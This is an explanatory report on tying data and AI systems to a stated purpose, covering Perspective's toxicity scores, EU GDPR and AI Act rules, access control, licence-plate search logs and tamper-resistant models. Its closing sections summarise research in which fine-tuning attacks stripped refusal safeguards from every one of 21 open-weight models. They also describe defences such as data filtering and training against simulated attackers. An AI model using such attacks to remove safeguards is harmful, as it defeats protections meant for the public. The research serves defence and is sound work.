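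Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how Perspective's scores for the same text had changed over time. In February 2023 they rescored the sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The number that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 in the original scoring, done in 2020 or earlier, to 11,676.

They then rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models. On the benchmark's main measure of toxicity, 13 models received different scores and 24 changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, while the least toxic models hardly moved. Rescoring also lowered the average worst-case toxicity score of a method for reducing toxicity, which other researchers had published only months earlier, from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent. Anyone who compared a new method's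 fresh scores with an old method's published ones could have credited the new method with an improvement that came from Jigsaw's update.

Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained such large differences. Jigsaw had a mailing list for updates but told users it could not notify them of every change. People who used the service to compare models needed fixed, numbered versions, which moderators had much less reason to request.

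### An accepted but poorly tested use

It is hard to call the reuse illegitimate, because Jigsaw owned the tool, advised researchers on filtering and publicly welcomed the new purpose. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, had offered early access partly to support research. Koops defines function creep as involving a change that people have not sufficiently acknowledged, but published papers described this one from the start. However, nobody asked the people whose dialect the filters removed, and Jigsaw could not consent on their behalf.

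Researchers relied on the scores before testing them properly. Gehman and colleagues' check on 200 texts was reasonable for a first paper but weak support for an industry standard. Researchers also used the toxicity score to measure things outside its definition of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective detected political incivility poorly at every threshold. Its best F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.33.

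There is a serious case for using a shared measure, even an imperfect one. Without a common score, each developer could have picked whichever test made its own model look safest. People cannot read billions of documents, and reading abuse all day harms the people who do it. Longpre and colleagues describe Perspective as far more accurate than older rule-based filters, such as lists of rude words. Hartmann and colleagues, among its sternest critics, grant that it detected hate speech better than academic models in realistic tests. They also point out that its faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it.

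That case supports using the scores for an inexpensive first comparison. It is weaker when the same tool both filters the training data and scores the model's output. If Perspective wrongly scores a dialect as toxic, a filter based on it removes the dialect from the training data, the model stops producing it, and Perspective then scores the model's output as less toxic. Welbl and colleagues avoided this circularity by having people rate a sample of the output, which other developers could also have done.

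The documentation seems to have made careful researchers more candid, but it did not stop them from using Perspective to score language models' output. Gehman and colleagues cited the model card. Welbl and colleagues wrote that this use took Perspective outside its "intended use case", and went ahead with extra checks. Only Jigsaw could have refused the use, and it approved. A fuller card would therefore not have required anyone to decide differently, but it might have prompted earlier tests on dialects and machine-written text.

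Model cards have since become the default introductory document on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. In *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) analysed 265 documents for open models and found that developers often restrict uses but seldom give concrete advice on reducing risks. They did not measure how many users comply with the restrictions.

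### The closure and the replacements

Jigsaw will shut Perspective down after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. It stopped taking new requests for access in February and will not help users move to another service.

Perspective's closure will make many published results impossible to check. Pozzobon and colleagues had advised researchers to rescore old text whenever they compared it with new text, which will no longer be possible from January. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets so that researchers can still study how it behaved. The archive cannot be used to score new models' output, so a model released in 2027 will not be comparable with earlier models on Perspective's scale. Hartmann and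 colleagues have asked Jigsaw to publish the models and the raters' instructions.

Hartmann and colleagues describe several other tools that developers can now use. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with 13 fixed categories, but it can change the model behind the service's "latest" label, so scores can still shift. Detoxify, an open model, was trained on comments that Jigsaw had labelled, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are language models that check text against a written policy. The operator supplies this policy and can therefore define harmful text for the intended use, rather than rely on a definition meant for comment sections. However, researchers with different policies will get different results from the same model, and few record their policy's wording carefully.

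Developers can download Llama Guard and ShieldGemma and keep a fixed copy, but a hosted service can shut down, as Perspective will. Users of the free hosted version of NVIDIA's *nemotron-3-content-safety*, a newer classifier for unsafe content, already see a notice to switch to another model.

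## European rules that tie an AI system to its intended purpose

Jigsaw's model card for Perspective was only advice, but European law attaches legal duties to a stated purpose, through the GDPR for personal data and the EU AI Act for AI systems. Under both laws, the organisation that wants to use the data or sell the system writes the purpose itself, so the effect of these duties depends heavily on how the laws treat a very broad purpose.

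### Purpose limitation in data protection law

Article 5 of the GDPR allows organisations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". They may not later process the data in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Lawyers call this purpose limitation. A new use can differ from the original one as long as the two are compatible, and research and statistics count as compatible if suitable safeguards are in place. An organisation may also go ahead if the people concerned consent or a law permits the new use. Otherwise, it must weigh five factors from Article 6:

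- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, with more caution for sensitive information such as health records
- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

An employer might want to train a ranking tool on CVs from past vacancies. Both purposes concern recruitment, and the employer can remove the names. But the applicants expected a decision about one job, and a CV may reveal an illness or trade union membership. A lawyer could argue for or against the new use being compatible with the original purpose, and the employer makes the first judgement. The fourth factor covers consequences for the past applicants, but not for future applicants the tool would rank.

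A broad first purpose makes the test easy to avoid. If the employer had told applicants it would use their CVs "to improve recruitment", it could say that training a ranking tool was not a new purpose. In 2013 the EU's data protection authorities, acting as the Article 29 Working Party, advised that phrases such as "improving users' experience" and "future research" are usually too vague without more detail. They were interpreting an older directive, but the GDPR kept its wording on this point. A vague purpose still remains in effect until a regulator or court objects to it, as the catch-all in the US notice for border records did for years.

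### How the AI Act defines intended purpose

Purpose limitation covers personal data, not software, so it does not restrict the uses for which a company can sell a face-matching program that contains no facial data. The AI Act does cover the program, and it defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as stated in the instructions for use, sales material and other statements, and technical documentation. The provider therefore sets the purpose before the system goes on sale.

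A system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas such as biometrics, employment, law enforcement and border control. AI inside certain regulated products can also be high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test and document it, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment. The Act imposes few duties for most other systems.

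The European Commission's draft guidelines on Annex III use a border gate as an example. A gate that compares a traveller's face with the passport photograph is not high-risk, because it only verifies an identity. If the operator also compares the face with a criminal database, the system becomes high-risk, because it then performs remote biometric identification.

The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse and warn deployers about them. But foreseeable misuse does not in itself make a system high-risk, so a provider who expects customers to misuse an ordinary office tool has no duty under these rules to assess that risk.

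Article 26 places a matching duty on deployers, who must take steps to ensure that they use a high-risk system according to its instructions. This makes purpose-binding a legal requirement, but it too applies only to systems already high-risk.

### When a deployer takes on the provider's duties

Article 25 deals with changes after the sale. A deployer, distributor or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

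- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which then remains high-risk
- modifies the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last rule addresses deployers putting a system to a new use without a fresh review. It requires the deployer to do the work that a provider would have done for that use. The original provider must cooperate and share the necessary documentation, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

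It is uncertain what counts as modifying a purpose. A deployer who retrains a model has changed the model itself, while one who types a new request into a chatbot has changed only how it is used. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, has asked the Commission to specify when deployers take over a provider's duties, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*.

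### The draft guidelines on evidence of purpose

The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The consultation closed on 23 July. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

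In the draft's general principles, the European Commission advises providers to describe a system's intended use with "no ambiguity regarding its scope". The Commission also counts contracts, terms of service and usage policies as evidence of purpose, in addition to the materials the Act lists. If these materials present a system as suited to all sorts of tasks and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This applies especially when the system can perform such uses and the provider could reasonably foresee them.

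In the earlier cases, broad wording helped whoever wanted a new use, but under the draft guidelines it makes the provider take on the duties for every high-risk use that the description does not rule out. This gives the provider a reason to write a more detailed description before anyone asks for one.

The Commission writes that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. Limits must be clear, concrete and consistent "across all materials". WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high-risk under EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's commentary, goes slightly further, concluding that broad disclaimers and generic contract exclusions cannot help a provider avoid high-risk status. The Commission's draft leaves room for an exclusion that nothing else contradicts. One line in the terms would probably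 not keep an assistant advertised for every kind of office work out of the high-risk category, but a specific exclusion in the contract, instructions and sales material probably would. The relevant paragraph of the draft doesn't require the provider to make the excluded use technically impossible.

### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company receives 200 applications for a job. A manager uploads the CVs to a general chatbot and asks for the best five candidates.

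Annex III of the EU AI Act lists the evaluation of job applicants as a high-risk use. One of the European Commission's examples is a tool that produces a list of the "top 5 candidates". The tool is high-risk even though recruiters can override the list, because the ranking is a main input to their decision.

Article 6(3) exempts listed systems from high-risk classification if they only perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, detect departures from past decision patterns, or prepare for a later assessment. A program that converts CVs into a standard format might qualify, but one that ranks candidates does not, because it evaluates them. Ranking also counts as profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, and the Act never exempts a listed system that profiles people.

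Who must meet the provider's duties then depends on what the chatbot's provider wrote.

| What the provider's materials do | Is the chatbot high-risk as sold? | Who has the provider's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Advertise it for choosing staff | Yes | The chatbot's provider |
| Present it as suited to any task, with no exclusions | Yes, under the draft | The chatbot's provider |
| Exclude hiring in the terms but show a recruiter ranking CVs in an advertisement | Yes, under the draft | The chatbot's provider |
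| Exclude hiring clearly and everywhere | No | The employer, if its use counts as modifying the purpose |

The software and the manager's request are identical in every row. If the original provider has excluded hiring everywhere, the employer would itself become a provider and would need technical documentation and a risk management system for a chatbot it did not build. The original provider would not have to hand over its own documents. A careful employer would conclude that it should use something else, but some employers might carelessly overlook their new legal status.

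The Act requires a new decision here but leaves it mostly to the employer. The provider of a hiring system carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body, so an employer that has become the provider would assess its own use. A market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, can intervene later, but it would first have to find out about the ranking.

DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reads the rules differently, with the user of a multi-purpose system defining its intended purpose. That is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which refers to the provider's intention. DLA Piper also notes that the draft guidelines in effect presume that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. Many providers openly promote their systems for recruitment or public-sector decisions, so the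 firm thinks high-risk status may be hard to avoid.

### The industry's objection

Large AI companies object that nearly every general-purpose model would become high-risk, because people can use such a model for almost anything. Dantas, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the forum that advises the Commission on the Act, reports and rejects this objection in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*. Dantas argues that the draft does not classify systems by capability alone. A system becomes high-risk because its provider presents it as able to do anything and does not genuinely exclude the sensitive uses, so the provider can either exclude those uses or accept the duties.

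The Commission's examples support Dantas on this point. According to a footnote, a tool for selecting tenders isn't high-risk merely because it could in theory evaluate an offer from a self-employed person. Dantas also argues that companies can restrict their models, since they already train them to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. That comparison is less convincing because ranking CVs is very similar to ordinary work such as comparing documents. A model that refused everything similar would also refuse a job seeker who wanted to know which draft of a CV was better.

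A better legal objection is that the Commission first separates intended purpose from foreseeable misuse, then uses foreseeability to help decide the purpose of a broadly marketed system. A court might find that this stretches the definition of intended purpose. The Commission's position is strong when a company advertises its assistant for any task, because the definition covers sales material, but weaker when the company has described some uses and not mentioned hiring.

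### Combined systems and agents

An employer, or a company that sells hiring software, could split the ranking of applicants between several programs. One extracts qualifications from CVs, another compares them with the job description, and a third drafts interview invitations. The Commission would treat the programs as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person. A program that would be exempt by itself loses its exemption unless it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't feed into the decision.

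The same rule covers AI agents, which carry out a chain of steps with little supervision, if their combined actions serve an "intended high-risk purpose". A later paragraph in the draft is worded more broadly and could be read as denying the Article 6(3) exemption to any listed system that is part of an agentic one. The final version should clarify which is meant.

Agents also make it harder to say what anyone intended. If a manager tells a general office agent to fill a vacancy, the agent may rank the applicants as one of many steps, even though nobody wrote down ranking as a purpose. The consequences for the applicants are the same as if someone had. The rule on broad descriptions would probably make the agent's provider responsible if it had sold the agent for any office task. If the provider had excluded hiring, the employer would again have to determine whether its request modified the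 purpose.

Adding one function can also change a system's class. The Commission would exempt from the high-risk class a program that uses a recruiter's list of tasks and required skills to write job advertisements. If the program also selected the required skills, it would be high-risk, because the selection could decide who has a chance of getting the job. A provider might present this addition as a small software update. Koops calls this kind of gradual change function creep.

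### Assessments and permission for each use

Some deployers must write something close to a use description of their own. Under Article 27, public bodies and certain private companies must assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it. They describe the process in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, the groups of people affected, the likely harms and the human oversight. They must notify the regulator of the results and update the assessment if relevant facts change. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template until 15 January 2027.

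The duty is only to notify a regulator, not to ask for permission. It doesn't apply to most private employers, so the company with 200 applicants wouldn't have to comply.

The Act is much stricter about police use of real-time facial recognition in public places. It permits this only for three aims: finding certain victims and missing people, preventing a serious threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance and consider its limits on time, place and people. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours.

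Under such a rule, the Delhi police could not have decided on their own to extend their system from finding missing children to use at a political rally. The rule combines a nearly complete description of the use with a decision-maker outside the police. However, it covers only live identification, and the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

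### What the 2026 amendment changed

The EU amended the AI Act with Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council gave its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the regulation is dated 8 July. The regulation left the definitions of intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse unchanged but postponed most of the rules that depend on them.

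| Systems | Original start of high-risk duties | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside safety checks | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards for providers to follow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

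In the chatbot example, nobody has the high-risk duties until December 2027. The GDPR still applies to the CVs, including its limits on decisions made by software alone. The Act also generally exempts systems already on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly. An employer who gave an old system a new purpose could argue that its design had not changed. The Act's preamble supports the opposite view, because it equates a significant change with a substantial modification, which can include a change of purpose.

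The amendment also restricts the purpose for which developers may use some data. They may sometimes process sensitive data, such as information about ethnicity, to find and correct bias in an AI system. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the conditions. Developers must put technical limits on reuse of the data, may not pass it to others, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

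### The ban on non-consensual intimate images

Most of the Act's original bans depend on purpose or use. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer its staff's emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, but a shop may be able to use similar software on its customers under the high-risk rules. The ban on social scoring also draws on purpose limitation. Among other things, it forbids scoring people on their social behaviour or personality if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

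The amendment added a ban that uses a different test and took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without the person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

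According to the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a provider breaks the ban by supplying such a system in either of two situations:

1. Making the material is the system's intended purpose.
2. The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the material a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that people observe or report.

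The ban covers foreseeable misuse and weak safeguards as well as declared purpose. A company that sells a general image generator cannot avoid the ban by forbidding nudes in its terms if anyone can get them with a simple request. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, so a company whose staff use the generator for advertisements does not break it.

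This test is better suited to general-purpose systems than the rules on hiring are. Under the draft guidelines, a provider can exclude hiring in its documents without making the chatbot any less able to rank applicants, but for intimate images it has to change what the system does. However, words such as "reasonable", "adequate" and "reliably" are vague in the requirements engineers' sense, and providers and courts will have to decide how many failures are too many.

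Lawmakers could not simply copy the test into the rules on hiring, because they want companies to be able to rank applicants with AI under proper controls, but want nobody to make these images. It is also easier to recognise a nude than to tell whether a comparison of two CVs will decide who gets a job. Even with images, a system cannot detect whether the person consented, so a cautious provider may block sexual images of any identifiable person, including some that would be lawful.

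### Binding trained models to a purpose

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025) that purpose limitation should cover trained models as well as personal data. Whoever trains a model would have to state its purpose, and nobody could use it for anything else.

In their main example, medical researchers train a model on patients' data to help with diagnosis, and somebody later uses the model to screen job applicants. The patients may have agreed to the research, and the researchers may have protected their records well. But the GDPR applies only to personal data. If the researchers made the training data anonymous, or if nobody can recover information about the patients from the model, purpose limitation no longer restricts how the model is used. In 2024 the EU's data protection authorities advised that some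 models trained on personal data are not anonymous, so the GDPR may still apply to those.

The people at risk in this example are mainly the applicants, who may never have been patients or given the researchers any data. The GDPR protects them when the employer runs the model, and its limits on using health information are especially strict. But by then the employer already has a tool for inferring illness, and an applicant may not know that it exists. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to apply earlier, when someone transfers the model or changes its purpose.

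The AI Act only partly covers this case. Article 25's rule on changing a system's purpose applies only to systems that were not already high-risk. If the medical system was not, the employer would become a provider, with a provider's duties. If it was, the employer would be breaking the instructions for use, and might also have made a substantial modification if it altered the system. The Act mostly allows the new use once the employer has met the duties, whereas Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would forbid it because it falls outside the stated purpose.

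A model trained to detect one disease may turn out to help with another, but their proposal, applied strictly, would prevent doctors from using it for the second disease until it had been approved again. The GDPR's compatibility test could soften this, since a second diagnosis is much closer to the original purpose than hiring is. But the developer would still write the original purpose, and one as broad as "to improve health" would allow many uses.

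Rules that tie an AI system to its intended purpose are hardest to apply to general-purpose models, because these have no single purpose. The AI Act defines such a model by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". A developer could state the purpose as "to assist with language tasks", but the rule would then exclude almost no uses. Requiring one narrow purpose would prevent developers from offering frontier models in their present form, and people would lose many harmless uses along with the dangerous ones.

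One answer is to list forbidden uses instead of permitted ones, but this permits any use that nobody thought to forbid. Another is to apply the intended-purpose rules to the systems that companies build from a general model. A hospital that adapts a general model to summarise patients' notes can state whose notes it will summarise, who will read the summaries and for which decisions, although the model's original developer could not have.

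## Technical ways to bind data and models to a purpose

A hospital that has stated what its system is for still has to prevent staff, software and outsiders from using it for other purposes. Engineers have tried to build this limit into the technology. Some label data with its permitted purposes or check logs for actions that don't match the stated purpose. Others train models that are hard to adapt to a forbidden task, or restrict what an AI agent can access.

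### Purpose-based access control

Purpose-based access control extends ordinary access control by checking why someone wants data as well as who they are. Each piece of data has a list of allowed purposes, each request includes a purpose, and the system checks that purpose against the list before releasing the data. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2004) describes a version for company databases.

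In one approach, purposes form a tree with "general purpose" at the top and branches such as administration, shipping and marketing. Marketing divides into direct and third-party marketing. Permission for one purpose covers everything below it. A prohibition covers everything below it and everything above it, because a request for "marketing" could include the third-party marketing that a customer has refused. A prohibition overrides a conflicting permission.

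The table applies these rules to the recorded incomes of three customers from their example. Paul and Jack allow general use of their income data, while John allows only administrative use.

| Customer | Prohibited purpose | Request for "marketing" | Request for "direct marketing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | Marketing | Withheld | Withheld |
| Paul | None | Released | Released |
| Jack | Third-party marketing | Withheld | Released |

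If Paul is the only customer whose income may be used for marketing, an employee who asks for customers' incomes for that purpose receives only his. The system adds this check to the query automatically, and a company can label a whole table, a column, a row or a single entry by purpose.

The declared purpose is the weak point of these systems. Byun and colleagues describe three ways to determine it. A company can register each program for one purpose, the system can infer the purpose from the circumstances (for example, someone in the shipping department opens an address in a shipping program during working hours), or employees can state it themselves. Byun and colleagues chose the last option, which is the simplest, and acknowledged that it requires "complete trust on the users". They planned to add a check against the employee's job. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with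 GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) reviews later designs, some of which let a purpose belong under several broader ones, or also state who may receive the data and how long they may keep it.

Software can compare labels only if somebody has already decided which purposes are acceptable. European data protection law also allows data to be used for a new purpose that is compatible with the old one. In *Data Repurposing through Compatibility*, Biega (2023) examined whether software could judge compatibility and concluded that it could supply evidence but not decide. Suppose a film service adds a new genre and wants to use customers' old ratings to recommend it. Software can measure how similar the genres are, but a person has to decide how much similarity is enough. Even whether the data are sensitive is hard to settle, because film ratings can be used to predict a person's sexual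 orientation.

### The reason field in licence-plate searches

US police use roadside cameras to record passing vehicles, then search the records to find where a car has been. Flock Safety supplies many of these systems. Since July 2025, a Virginia law has required police to report "the specific purposes of the queries" and the type of offence under investigation. WVTF's *Virginia police search vehicle surveillance data 24/7. ‘Why?’ isn’t always clear* (2026) describes reporters' findings from 200,000 search logs covering the law's first months.

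On the day the law took effect, a driver in Norfolk ran out of fuel and called for help. The driver had an outstanding warrant and sped off when police arrived, injuring an officer. Officers ran nearly 900 searches for the car. The reasons they entered included "assault on LEO" (a law enforcement officer), "stolen", "Suspect", "inv" and "123".

These searches had a legitimate purpose, but nobody could tell that from an entry such as "123". An entry of "investigation" doesn't show whether a search was legitimate either. The news outlet Wisconsin Examiner found that it was the only reason given for nearly 20,000 searches in Wisconsin. Almost any police search could count as part of an investigation, so the word would belong near the top of a purpose tree. A rule that allows it excludes very little, and an officer looking up a former partner can enter it too.

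Better software has not solved this. In June 2025 Flock introduced a filter that it said would block impermissible searches, but according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, officers found that it accepted "investigation" and even "hehehe". Flock later replaced the text box with a menu of reasons, which prevents nonsense entries but also shows dishonest users which answers will work.

A vague search reason does not prove misuse. One deputy in Northampton County, Virginia, gave "suspicious activity" or "suspicious vehicle" as the reason for more than 500 searches. The sheriff told reporters that these reasons were too general, but that the deputy worked on drug cases and had searched for legitimate purposes. A criminologist quoted by WVTF thought that poor training or paperwork shortcuts might explain many such entries. An outsider would need the case files to check whether the searches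 were legitimate, and the ACLU of Oregon points out that nobody can realistically request the file for every search in a log.

EFF, a digital rights group, analysed millions of Flock searches and blames the lack of a warrant requirement for police using the system well beyond specific criminal investigations. A warrant requirement would make officers give their reason for a search to a judge, who can refuse it, instead of just typing it into a text box.

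### A formal definition of acting for a purpose

Access control systems generally assume that somebody already knows which actions serve which purpose. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) proposes that an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan that serves that purpose as well as possible.

They represent planning as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choices with uncertain results. It has five parts:

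- states, which describe the situation, such as "the X-ray is unclear"
- actions available in each state
- the probability that an action in one state leads to each other state
- a reward for each action, which here measures how well it serves the purpose
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a later reward worth less than an earlier one.

A plan assigns an action to every state. The best plan has the highest expected total discounted reward. Tschantz and colleagues also exclude plans with actions that could be dropped without lowering that reward, since an unnecessary action isn't for the purpose.

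Their example is a hospital doctor who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. The doctor may send patients' records there only for treatment. Nine times out of ten, the X-ray is clear enough for an immediate diagnosis. Otherwise the doctor has to send it to the practice, whose test succeeds 80 per cent of the time. A diagnosis has a reward of 12, and sending the record has none in itself. With γ set at 0.9 for illustration, the values are:

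- Clear X-ray: diagnosing at once is worth 12. Sending the record first and then diagnosing is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8.
- Unclear X-ray: sending the record is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64. Stopping is worth 0.

Sending a clear X-ray only delays the diagnosis, so the best treatment plan can't include it, but it can include sending an unclear one, even if the test then fails.

Now suppose the doctor's purpose is profit, and each referral has a reward of 9. The best plan is then to send every record. If the log shows that the doctor sent a clear X-ray, the auditor can rule out treatment as the sole purpose. If the X-ray was unclear, the log fits both plans, and the auditor can't tell whether the doctor sent it for treatment or for profit.

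Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove from a log that someone obeyed an "only for treatment" rule, because some other purpose could nearly always explain the same actions. They think this matters little, since even a doctor with another purpose would at least be doing what a doctor concerned only with treatment would do. That is reassuring for a patient whose record the doctor sends, but less so when the harm comes later. For example, a police officer might run exactly the searches that an investigation needs and then also use the results to harass someone.

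To see whether their definition matches ordinary usage, they surveyed people online about a hospital that may share records with an outside specialist only for treatment, and analysed 187 people's answers. In the scenarios, a case worker shares a record either to treat the patient or to cut costs, and the specialist either succeeds or fails.

| Goal of the case worker's plan | Treatment succeeded? | Said the case worker obeyed the rule | Said the case worker broke it |
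|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Yes | 97% | 2% |
| Treat the patient | No | 95% | 4% |
| Cut costs | Yes | 24% | 71% |
| Cut costs | No | 17% | 79% |

Most people judged the plan rather than the result. However, the survey explicitly described the case worker's plan, which the researchers acknowledge may have led people to think about planning. Real auditors don't have such a description and must infer the plan from what someone did.

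Judging whether searches were proper requires knowing the circumstances. The Institute for Justice, a law firm challenging warrantless license plate searches in Norfolk, lists the case of a Florida deputy arrested in September 2026 for allegedly making 300 Flock searches for a woman he wanted to date. Reporters had noticed unusual patterns in the audit data. But Norfolk officers had good reason to run three times as many searches for one car. The number of searches is informative only alongside the circumstances, such as an injured officer and a fleeing driver, and a reason field that contains "123" doesn't record them.

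The method also requires someone to build the model and score how well each action serves the purpose. That is feasible for a routine procedure with few steps, but difficult for police work in general. And a person can use information without taking any distinctive action. In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, Tschantz and colleagues extended the definition to this case by modeling a person who plans without knowing the full situation and can change the plan after learning more.

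### Models that resist a blocked task

A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can't later refuse a use of the model the way a database owner can refuse a request. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and fine-tune it, or train it further on new examples. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposes making the weights a poor starting point for a harmful task, and aims to leave an attacker no better off using the model than starting from scratch.

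The method trains the model against a simulated attacker:

1. The attacker takes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it on the blocked task for several steps.
2. The developer's software measures how badly each of these copies does on the blocked task, and how well the original does on the task it is meant to keep.
3. It adjusts the original so that future attackers will do worse while the wanted task still works.
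4. It repeats this many thousands of times with new examples.

Training lowers L − (1/K)(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_K), where L is the model's error on the wanted task and H_k is its error on the blocked task after the attacker's k-th step. The minus sign means that training rewards failure on the blocked task. The method includes a correction for yes-or-no tasks, because a model that always gave the wrong answer would reveal the right one.

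The researchers tested the method on short professional biographies. The desired task was to identify the person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they" or "their", because otherwise even an untrained model could learn to identify gender from ten examples. An attacker made 50 attempts to find the best way to fine-tune the protected model, and the researchers repeated this search six times.

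The protected model still identified professions well, but it was almost no better at learning the blocked task than a model with random weights, however many examples it was given. An older method, which removes information about gender without simulating later fine-tuning, gave no protection. Simulating 16 fine-tuning steps was enough to resist attackers who took up to 1,000.

This small demonstration used BERT-tiny, a language model that was very small even then, with one wanted task and one blocked task. The researchers did not test whether people could still adapt the protected model to other useful tasks. An attacker with plenty of examples might also succeed by training a model from scratch, in which case the protection would only increase the computation needed.

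The developer must also name the blocked task in advance and collect examples of it, so the method helps with known dangers but not with uses that nobody foresaw. It blocks helpful uses of a task along with harmful ones. For example, preventing a model from inferring personal characteristics could stop a government from finding members of a minority, but it could also stop a researcher from checking a hiring tool for bias.

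### How well the limits survive fine-tuning

Later tests on larger models have been discouraging for safeguards that developers add after the main training. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight language models and searched for the most effective settings of each attack. The models included base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, and models that had gone through further training. Five had extra defences, one of them based on a similar idea of training against simulated attackers.

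At least one attack worked on each of the 21 models. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model complies with harmful requests, every model reached more than 0.74 while losing at most a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge. Where developers had trained a model to refuse, the attacks only had to remove that behavior, not teach the model anything new.

Developers can instead try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) after removing documents related to biological threats. The stronger filter removed about 8 per cent of the main collection by dropping any document that contained at least two terms from a list. The filtered models did as well on unrelated subjects as a model trained without filtering.

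The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had usually undone earlier safeguards. The test questions covered background knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make one.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by making models worse at a subject during training, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They filtered out medical documents and trained on the rest, but after every 50 steps they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to make the model predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

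| Millions of tokens needed, by model size | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by about 20 in the largest model, with little effect on how well the model handled general text. The model did somewhat worse on biology, which overlaps with medicine. But the attacker still needed only 2.09 million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the text used to train that model, so a determined attacker could manage it.

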